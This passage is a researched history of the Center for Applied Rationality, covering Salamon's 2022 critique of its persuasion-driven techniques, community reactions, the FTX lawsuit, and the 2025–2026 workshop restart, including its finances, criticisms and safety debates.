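In an afterthought to her answer, Salamon described CFAR's purpose more bluntly than its public statements had. She wrote that in practice she had mostly been trying to help MIRI recruit, and had put only some effort into an art of human rationality. She said CFAR had at first sincerely presented itself as the community's rationality project, but that this later became "accumulated branding we didn't mean but didn't update". She guessed that CFAR would now focus less on AI and more on something like general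 sanity.

### Salamon's explanation

Salamon had also said in the thread that CFAR seemed to have run into the same problem as nearly every self-help movement since the 1960s. She didn't say what the problem was, but recommended a four-hour documentary. A commenter who didn't want to watch it offered her five guesses to accept or reject. She replied in June with a long post, *Comment reply* (2022), which she labelled "personal guesswork".

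Salamon was trying to explain why CFAR hadn't got further towards an art of rationality that helps people with hard problems such as AI risk. On LessWrong, a pupil who repeats approved words without understanding them is "guessing the teacher's password". She thought CFAR's teachers had been guessing the students' password, drifting towards whatever participants rewarded because that was easier than finding out what worked.

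Part of the trouble was that nobody at CFAR understood the mind well enough to tell good techniques from bad ones. Salamon had heard several stories of children who resolved never to get angry, to avoid being like an angry parent, but who only cut themselves off from their anger. Adults can make subtler mistakes of the same kind, which are hard to correct because people have to judge the change with the mind they have altered.

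Mixed motives made such mistakes more likely. Participants wanted to seem impressive or to please a teacher, teachers wanted influence, and organisations wanted recruits whose behaviour they could predict. Even someone working alone could have a motive that led to mistakes. Many people asked Salamon to help them work more hours and shorten their periods of depression or burnout. She thought such periods often let people change direction for the better, so a technique that removed them could keep someone committed to a bad plan.

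Regular tests on outside problems might have caught some of these errors. Yudkowsky had proposed that teachers of rationality should have to earn respect by doing something difficult besides teaching it. CFAR had no such rule. It kept a class if the staff found it convincing, and if students liked it and seemed changed by it.

Salamon thought most groups would have struggled to do better. Suppose one instructor spends a month testing whether a technique helps programmers find bugs, while another spends it improving a class that students already love. The first may end up with a disappointing result, and the second will have a better class. Colleagues and students will give more attention to the second instructor, and the first will be tempted to stop testing.

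Salamon had once hoped that participants' own goals would provide the test. But many wanted to do well in a career or improve their public speaking. People can feel they are making progress at those by getting better at influencing others or themselves, without gaining a more accurate picture of the world. She thought mathematics, programming and woodwork were better tests because success in them depends less on persuasion.

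### Why AI safety did not supply the test

AI safety partly met CFAR's need for an outside problem, because Salamon cared about it intensely and persuasion can't make an unsafe system safe. But nobody could tell within a year whether a class had reduced the danger. The lawyer who opposed CFAR's new focus in 2016 had similarly argued that progress on AI risk is hard to measure.

Staff could tell much sooner whether a workshop had moved people towards careers in AI safety or made them more likely to defer to MIRI. Salamon believed that people would take AI risk seriously if they reasoned better, so she could regard these changes as signs of better reasoning. She now thought those signs had often led her to favour techniques that influenced people. At AIRCS she also avoided asking ignorant questions about neural networks, and chose classes partly to make the staff look competent.

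However, some of the programmes that supported MIRI's research did help CFAR see what worked. One technique that gained credibility this way was a version of Focusing adapted for researchers. Focusing is a method of attending to a vague feeling until one can put it into words.

Salamon's main example of what went wrong is internal double crux, a technique she developed partly from the way mathematicians read textbooks. A reader may check a proof and accept the theorem but still not see why it must be true. The reader then goes back and forth between the proof and their intuition until the theorem seems obvious. Internal double crux applies the same process to other beliefs. In one version, which took about 90 minutes, participants held a conversation with themselves about whether AI risk was real, until their explicit reasoning and their gut expectations agreed.

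In principle, someone with an impressive case for AI risk and a gut feeling that it's all nonsense might discover through the exercise that the feeling reflects a real flaw in the case. But Salamon wrote that she gave the exercise a prominent place at AIRCS and the MIRI summer programme in large part because it often persuaded people to take AI risk seriously. If she had chosen it to improve people's accuracy, she would also have had to count it as a success when someone rightly became less worried.

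She once used the technique with a man she calls Bob, who had burned out badly while working directly on AI safety. After the session he happily reported that he no longer worried much about burning out again. He went back to the work and burned out badly again about a year later.

Bob had good evidence for his worry, since he had already tried the work and it had gone badly. If the exercise had combined everything he knew, that evidence would have counted for a lot. Salamon guesses that people often used the technique to talk themselves into things they already had some motive to believe, and that their verbal reasoning overrode the rest of the mind even when the reasoning was wrong.

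She had several similar stories, but she didn't say how many people the technique had helped, and Bob might have gone back to work without it. One commenter was puzzled because they remembered instructors explicitly teaching people not to let one side overpower the other. Her account is stronger evidence of why she promoted the technique, because she knew her own reasons and they reflect badly on her.

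Salamon also accepted the commenter's suggestion that self-help groups drift towards becoming cults, and described one way this can happen. A group comes to believe that certain people can fix everyone's psychological bugs, and that anything in the way of the cause is probably a bug. Those people then have an excuse to pressure the minds of anyone below them. Her description closely matches the debugging she had admitted to the previous October.

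She thought that universities and middle-class American culture also discourage people from thinking freely, so she did not conclude that CFAR should have stayed closer to the mainstream. She suspected that CFAR had got worse partly by copying ordinary management and public relations, and that the community of 2008 to 2010 had more of the true spirit of rationality than CFAR did in 2018.

### How LessWrong answered

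LessWrong users pick the best posts of an earlier year in an annual review, and a page saved by Longterm Wiki shows Salamon's post in "Best of LessWrong 2022". One reviewer called it the most important entry for anyone who wanted a "martial art of rationality", at least until someone found the art, and compared it to a skull at the roadside, left by an earlier traveller as a warning.

Like karma, this was a judgement of the post rather than of CFAR. In the comments on *Comment reply*, several people defended the organisation against its founder. One thought it had got "quite far" and worried that readers would remember the post as "how CFAR failed". Another had "permanently upgraded" their sense of agency at the workshops, but would have been surprised if most participants had done the same. A third had never attended because CFAR seemed "far too culty", but had found the 2019 handbook full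 of useful tips. Trigger-action plans had become a core part of how this reader approached things.

The commenter who thought CFAR had got quite far also credited it with a balanced workshop, which is harder to design than it sounds. People tend to underestimate how long projects will take and to give too little weight to distant rewards, and these two errors can partly cancel out. Suppose a student starts a worthwhile degree only because she thinks it will take three years instead of five. A course that corrects her estimate but not her impatience may stop her from ever starting the degree, leaving her worse off.

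The same commenter wondered how much of the trouble came from CFAR's surroundings. The commenter argued that people in the San Francisco Bay Area are unusually good at producing persuasive ideas and raising money for them, so they may badly need training in rationality, but the area may be a poor place to develop it. Someone else compared combining a rationality camp with an AI safety camp to mixing oxygen and hydrogen. Salamon disagreed. She thought people could sometimes tell whether they were making progress on basic questions such as what intelligence is, and that work on each subject could help with the other if the teachers' motives were good.

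CFAR could also have tried harder to measure rationality. A commenter, apparently writing as an insider, knew of no sustained attempt to create a standardised test. Staff had looked at the problem briefly, found it hard and moved on. The psychologist Keith Stanovich, once a CFAR adviser, had published work on such a test in 2016, and the commenter guessed that almost nobody at CFAR had read it.

Salamon made her most serious concession after a commenter said that CFAR should have brought rationality to the masses. She first replied that this had not been the goal, but others quoted past supporters who had plainly thought it was. She then wrote, "I do think our public statements were deceptive", and described the deception as common but bad. She explained that CFAR's people had many conflicting visions, and that its fundraising appeals had tried not to disappoint supporters of any of them.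 She also corrected herself about the earliest plans, which had included clubs and schools for hundreds of thousands of people. By her account, CFAR had mostly given these up by its first minicamps and fundraiser in 2012.

In July 2022 the Guild of the Rose, an online group that had taught practical skills and decision-making since 2020, used a reply to Salamon's post to advertise its own approach. The reply got 133 karma. The Guild said it had seen many of the same problems in CFAR and had designed itself to avoid them. It asked members for at most three hours a week and taught skills such as personal finance and drawing decision trees, which members could test in everyday life. One reader answered that such a curriculum wouldn't go deep enough to help.

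Another of CFAR's founders gave a similar account to Salamon's in that discussion. According to this founder, CFAR had wanted to teach people to form accurate beliefs, but hardly anyone was interested, so it had slipped that material into what amounted to self-help. The classes had to be entertaining and at least seem effective. The founder thought CFAR had "dramatically failed" to take Goodhart's law seriously enough. Under this principle, a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it, as when a teacher who wants good reviews learns to please students instead of teaching them.

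### The FTX lawsuit

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which had collapsed in November 2022, sued CFAR in the bankruptcy court in Wilmington, Delaware, on 13 May 2024, according to the docket in PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024). The other defendants included Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong.

Lightcone was legally part of the CFAR non-profit but had its own staff and projects, including a hotel renovation, so the joint suit does not mean that FTX had paid for rationality workshops. In *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?*, a Lightcone staff member told EA Forum readers that Lightcone's finances would appear in CFAR's accounts.

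## The return of workshops in 2025 and 2026, and how LessWrong received it

CFAR started running workshops again with a "mini-workshop" in Berkeley, California, from 2 to 5 June 2025, as part of Arbor Summer Camp, a gathering of about 300 people. CFAR charged $750, plus $450 for the camp, and said the price was low because the programme was experimental. Arbor Summer Camp's *CFAR mini-workshop* lists two experienced instructors, Jack Carroll and Davis Kingsley. They planned to spend about half the time on old classes and half on new ones.

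In September 2025 CFAR announced two full-length pilot workshops, one on 5–9 November in California and the other on 21–25 January 2026 near Austin, Texas. The November workshop used the old format and was CFAR's first mainline workshop since the Czech series of 2022. CFAR reported afterwards that it had gone "quite well".

People earning over $170,000 a year paid $5,000, and those under 25 or earning less than $75,000 paid $2,000. Others paid an amount in between, and CFAR offered some financial aid. The top price was slightly below the 2012 fee adjusted for inflation. CFAR also kept its refund offer.

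CFAR now asked people to call it "a" Center for Applied Rationality, so that it wouldn't seem to be the central institution for the subject. One LessWrong user who had tried this expected blank stares, and CFAR then asked people to use the phrase only when it was easy.

All the instructors and curriculum developers now work very part-time, whereas full-time staff did most of this work before 2020. Salamon said CFAR made the change because many of the earlier instructors had a very hard time, and because people who depend on CFAR for their income and sense of purpose find it difficult to discuss whether it should close.

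### A different purpose

In late December CFAR (2025) published a series of posts to explain what it had changed its mind about and to raise money. In the main post, Salamon, now executive director, wrote that CFAR was "not backchained" from AI safety. Backchaining means starting from a desired outcome and working backwards to the steps that would produce it. An organisation that backchained from AI safety might admit a promising machine learning student over a more curious carpenter, and choose classes that made the student more likely to change careers.

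Salamon said that she used to judge people in much this way. She was constantly frightened about AI, and she was most interested in participants who might do good safety research, give money or spread the community's culture. She was too tired to care much about other skills they might have taught her. She now tries not to influence people unless she is equally willing to let them influence her.

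She wrote that her own motives "do and don't relate to AI safety" and promised a separate post about them. In the September thread she had already said she no longer wanted to be in "emergency mode" about AI. She also hoped, without claiming much confidence, that teaching people to trust their own judgement might make the rationalist community less inclined to help AI companies.

CFAR also stopped presenting itself as an effective altruist project. Salamon was wary of donors who wanted a proven way to turn money into saved lives, because CFAR wasn't offering one. CFAR was no longer trying to "raise the sanity waterline" either. It wanted people to come if they were interested, and to continue only if they could see the benefits for themselves fairly soon.

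Salamon explained this last condition with chess. A player who chooses her own moves finds out what was wrong with her reasoning when the moves fail. If she plays moves that a friend recommends, she learns less, because the reasoning wasn't hers. Similarly, participants who take up a strange mental habit because an instructor says it will eventually help with AI risk can't easily tell whether it is working. They also get practice at deferring to people about their own minds. Salamon, who wrote that she was speaking "from experience," feared this could make it easier for cults to recruit them.

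This is a much larger change in stated purpose than the one in 2016, when CFAR narrowed its mission to suit aims Salamon already held. However, the new principles are Salamon's own, and she described them as open to revision. She planned to review them every three months and announce any changes.

### What the new workshops teach

About two-thirds of the workshop is classic material, including trigger-action plans and the inner simulator. CFAR left out internal double crux, an exercise that Salamon had promoted partly because it persuaded people to take AI risk seriously. She now thinks the exercise is often harmful, and said CFAR had dropped it from mainline workshops shortly before the 2020 pause.

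The new third is mostly about "honoring who-ness". Salamon said she had no technical definition of who-ness, but offered pride, spark and authorship as rough synonyms. In one of her examples, a Go player is wondering halfway through a game whether her opponent can cause trouble in one corner and whether her last move was a waste. If a work call ends the game for good, she never finds out, and the state of mind she had built up around the game ends abruptly. Salamon thinks people also build up states of mind around friendships, hobbies and careers. She also thinks people often lack the energy for useful work more than they lack time or money.

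In November the new classes included one on pride and one based on Dale Carnegie's *How to Win Friends and Influence People*. Another covered question substitution, the habit of answering an easier question than the one asked. For example, someone who wants to know whether a new colleague is competent may instead judge whether he sounds confident. Participants judged one another, identified the easier questions they had used, and then checked their judgments by talking to the person they had judged. The class is a clear example of the exercises for correcting known biases that CFAR set out to invent in 2012.

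The most popular activity in the exit survey was "Questing", which took up three and a half hours of the last day. Participants worked in pairs, taking turns of about ten minutes in which one worked on anything they liked and the other helped as directed. Salamon wrote that people had felt hurried or even attacked in similar activities at older workshops, but that this one felt friendly.

She took this as a sign that CFAR had stopped trying to do things *to* its guests, and said that problem seemed to be solved. Her other evidence was that the instructors enjoyed reading the surveys and that Carroll had liked the participants "for the first time instead of feeling at war". When a reader found that remark sad, Carroll said it was an exaggeration. Carroll had always basically liked participants, but used to feel pressure to represent CFAR and its skills, and hid as much as possible outside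 classes. This is good evidence that teaching at CFAR had become more pleasant, but weaker evidence about the long-term effects on participants.

CFAR also published a list of problems it hadn't solved. Some staff thought that the old workshops had made it harder, or at least no easier, for people to exercise, learn slowly from textbooks or be happy in a steady job. One commenter replied that they had exercised substantially more after CFAR, and another said its techniques had helped them keep exercising. Salamon said that nobody could explain how the workshops changed people or tell whether the rationality techniques were responsible. She doubted that the workshops were just fun parties, because alumni often had a skill they had lacked before. In her example, alumni whose lawnmower broke when the shops were shut would at least notice that they could try to rent one from a gardener.

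In 2022 Salamon blamed CFAR's failures partly on its lack of outside tests, and in September 2025 she was still asking for ideas for such tests. She admired how people at Burning Man, a festival in the Nevada desert, experiment with their identities while also repairing complicated electronics, which either work or don't. One reader suggested woodcarving or pottery. Another offered data-analysis puzzles with definite answers, but these required laptops, and Salamon wasn't sure laptops would suit a retreat where people were supposed to be fully present.

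One reader asked why CFAR was still running retreats instead of trying weekly courses or clearly measurable experiments. Salamon answered that people take about two days to settle in, and that seeing others use a technique helps them find their own version of it. She had once failed to learn Andrew Critch's methods in several hours of private tutoring, then understood them in an hour when she watched him teach a class. But her experience with Critch supports group teaching, which a weekly course would also provide.

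### Money and pace

When the fundraiser began, CFAR had about $129,000, enough for four months. It had received $150,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $166,000 from a private donor earlier in 2025. The November workshop had lost about $28,400. CFAR expected these net costs in 2026:

| Item | Net cost |
|---|---|
| Administration | $72,000 |
| Venue in Bodega Bay, California | $20,000–50,000 |
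| About four mainline workshops | $130,600 |
| Curriculum development | $25,000 |

These come to roughly $250,000 to $280,000. CFAR set a basic target of $125,000, which would just about cover the gap, and a higher one of $200,000, which it thought would get it comfortably to the end of the year.

Salamon wrote that if CFAR couldn't pay its way under the new approach, her plan was "not to revert to our past ethos, it's to fold". But a shortage of donations wouldn't force her to do that soon, because CFAR could sell its venue, which she expected would pay for a few years of operations. She would look for other income first.

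In a 2026 update on the funding site Manifund, CFAR said that it had fallen short of its fundraising goal, without giving a total, and that it had spent the money on staff who were working on new workshops. It had held one workshop in January, and the next was due in September.

On 16 June, Kingsley and pregreene announced in *Upcoming CFAR Workshop* that a workshop would run from 30 September to 4 October in the San Francisco Bay Area. CFAR described it as a "mini-convention for rationalist hobbyists", with much the same mix of classes as before. It is unclear whether the workshop went ahead. If it did, it was only the second of about four mainline workshops planned for 2026.

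### Sabien's warning

Duncan Sabien, a former CFAR curriculum director, responded to the September announcement by saying he would "strongly discourage" his friends and family from going. He had overlapped with much of the current staff during his three years there, and he said some of them had agendas, often undisclosed, that could come before a participant's interests. He thought this hadn't been a problem for at least 95% of participants, but he didn't trust the staff to take proper care of people who were rethinking their lives in an isolated house, surrounded by instructors of higher status.

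Salamon denied it. "I did and do feel a duty of care," she wrote, adding that when she had an agenda that affected her dealings with a participant, such as recruiting for AI safety, she generally told them. She accepted that CFAR had damaged the way groups think together, but not that it had neglected basic honesty, kindness or participants' welfare. When another commenter said that disclosing a conflict of interest usually doesn't make people less biased, Salamon agreed that it didn't make her neutral.

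Someone who had worked with Salamon described the conflict at AIRCS, the recruitment workshops for MIRI, where staff might spend several days in deep personal conversations with someone and then decide quite quickly in a meeting that the person wasn't good enough. About a quarter of the programme was circling. The commenter thought that staff had handled this well overall, and knew of nobody whom staff had exploited or treated badly. But CFAR's website had openly described AIRCS as recruitment, so this account doesn't settle whether staff had hidden agendas elsewhere.

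Sabien wouldn't give details, partly because he didn't want to damage relationships in the community further. One reader objected that this left CFAR with an accusation it could never answer. Sabien said he was being as specific as he could.

LessWrong users can vote separately on whether they approve of a comment and whether they agree with it. At one point 18 people had voted on Sabien's warning, and its net agreement score was −2. He argued that this was the sort of split to expect if CFAR harmed a few people and treated the rest well. That is true, but the same split could arise if nobody had been harmed and readers disagreed about whom to trust. Some users' votes also count for more than others', so the score doesn't show how many people took each side.

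Salamon herself suspected that a number of past participants had suffered "subtle damage" to their skills, outlook or tastes, and expected that some future ones would too. She said she had also harmed people by trying to talk to parts of their minds that couldn't cope with outside pressure. Most of these people weren't mainline participants, and many were desperate to be useful to AI safety. She thought she was now better at avoiding this harm, but acknowledged that others might not have grounds to believe her.

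### Thinking in groups, and psychosis

The commenter Tsvi said the older workshops had often been very helpful but had also quite often damaged people's thinking. He argued that CFAR, and perhaps Salamon in particular, hadn't let newcomers help decide what the group was about. If newcomers learn which beliefs go with belonging to the group, they may adopt them without checking, and the group no longer benefits from their doubts. Tsvi thought CFAR had tried several fixes without solving the underlying problem. Salamon agreed that it was hard to fix and said this was more or less why the restart had taken five years.

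The September announcement advised people with a history of mania or psychosis to stay away, or at least to consult their psychiatrist. A user called Adele objected that CFAR was treating psychosis as an ordinary side effect. People with psychosis lose the ability to tell what is real, while rationality training is supposed to improve it, so Adele thought a good workshop should make vulnerable people safer.

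Salamon replied that about 1,800 people had attended CFAR's longer events, and that she knew of two full-blown manic or psychotic episodes during or soon after a workshop. One was in the early years. The other, in about 2018, came after a participant used cannabis they had got from someone else there. Both people had had, or may have had, a milder episode before. For comparison, she knew of one episode among people who had been accepted and had committed to coming but hadn't yet attended.

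These figures can't show how risky the workshops are. Even if Salamon had heard of every case, two in 1,800 is consistent with a true risk anywhere from about 1 in 7,000 to 1 in 250. She may also have missed some cases. The person who fell ill beforehand had to cancel, and gave the reason, but someone who fell ill a month after going home would have had no need to tell CFAR.

The comparison also depends on how long each group was at risk, which she didn't say. Suppose the same number of people waited eight weeks for their workshop, and "soon after" means within two weeks of its start. Then one episode before and two after would make the weekly rate eight times as high after the workshop began. If both periods lasted two weeks, the rate would be twice as high. With three cases in all, either difference could easily be chance.

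Adele accepted that CFAR might not be especially bad, but she was more worried about the rationalist community as a whole. By December Salamon had come to agree with much of Adele's view, including that a good rationality curriculum should leave people less vulnerable to psychosis. She added this to CFAR's list of things to work on.

### Supporters and other critics

Salamon reported that a sizable majority of the people she had heard from were enthusiastic, although several old friends and colleagues weren't sure that restarting was a good idea. A former staff member credited CFAR with giving them confidence, common sense and a readiness to disagree. Another commenter thought that most people who liked reading LessWrong would be glad they had gone to a workshop. One supporter was pleased that CFAR had kept so much of the classic material, and felt more confident encouraging people to attend.

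One alumnus, who had greatly enjoyed CFAR ten years earlier, said it had finally got them to study how to contribute to AI *capabilities*, or making AI more powerful. They now thought this was bad, and weren't sure that anything they had done since had made up for it. They worried that most ways of making people more effective end up helping the least cautious AI researchers. They didn't know how CFAR could prevent this, since its workshops had already encouraged people to think about consequences.

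A commenter called Richard, who had attended a joint MIRI and CFAR workshop in 2018, asked how CFAR differed from emotional-growth retreats such as the Landmark Forum and Art of Accomplishment. He had come to think that people make bad decisions mainly because of emotional blocks, and that someone who has almost never cried, for example, might first need to learn to let go. He thought most of CFAR's classes would get in the way, because they encourage people to keep checking whether things are true.

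Salamon wanted to combine emotional awareness with careful reasoning about how things work, which she thought those retreats did much less well. She thought people should notice a feeling before checking whether it is justified. Richard mostly agreed with the aim but doubted that people should *learn* both at once. Another commenter had taken an Art of Accomplishment course where participants were told to say something upsetting to their partner in an exercise. The commenter's partner cried, and the commenter saw no benefit.

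A new donor thought CFAR was neglecting AI tools. The donor expected people to increasingly use AI to help them reason, for instance to make rough estimates or mediate disagreements, and so thought a rationality organisation should study how to do this well.

Salamon also announced that CFAR was considering bringing back Valentine Smith, one of its founders, as a workshop instructor. About seven years earlier, CFAR had said he would have no further staff or volunteer role, though he remained welcome among the alumni. Salamon had worked with him for two years at a CFAR spin-off and found it comfortable and productive. She announced the idea in a fundraising post so that anyone who objected could decline to donate.

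### Accounts from newcomers

*My experience of the 2025 CFAR Workshop* (2026) is the fullest account by a new participant, who flew from Australia to the January workshop near Austin. The participant spent about six hours a day in classes of six to ten people. The best classes began with 20 minutes of practical examples, followed by 40 minutes of practice in pairs. In the evening, groups of three discussed their problems, and some people cried. The post had 83 karma, compared with 22 for the announcement of the autumn workshop.

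The author enjoyed the workshop and thought it taught the techniques better than the handbook could. In the class on question substitution, they realised they had been judging other people's happiness by imagining themselves in the same position. Advice from instructors during Questing saved the author at least 20 hours of research. They said similar advice was probably available elsewhere, but doubted they would have asked for it in a less open setting. Including the flights, they weren't sure the trip had been worth the time.

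*My experience of the 2025 CFAR Workshop* reports that its author didn't understand some of the more theoretical classes. In a later comment on the post, they singled out who-ness as hard to grasp, though more experienced rationalists had enjoyed it. CFAR's online test sessions reminded one volunteer of talk therapy, which is unusual in the part of rural Spain where he lives, and he wasn't sure how to behave in them.

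The Australian participant had gone partly because of CFAR's 2015 survey, and compared the workshops' effect on work satisfaction, as measured in the survey, to the effect of antidepressants. A commenter pointed out that the survey, unlike antidepressant trials, had no control group. The participant agreed, and suggested comparing CFAR's participants with people who go to other rationalist gatherings.

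The organiser of the unofficial 2024 LessWrong census had tried something similar, asking people whether they had been to a CFAR workshop and testing them for reasoning errors. In one test, some people estimated the chance that Russia and Ukraine would still be at war in 2026, and others estimated the chance that they would still be at war *and* Vladimir Putin would be dead. The second can't be more likely than the first, so higher estimates for it would reveal a mistake. The organiser described the method in reply to CFAR's September announcement but gave no results for alumni. They also warned that people who can afford a CFAR workshop may have been doing well before they went.

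In August 2026 CFAR still advertised its workshops with an average rating of 9.2 out of 10 and a small rise in life satisfaction after a year. Both results appeared under a heading for reviews of its pre-2020 programme.
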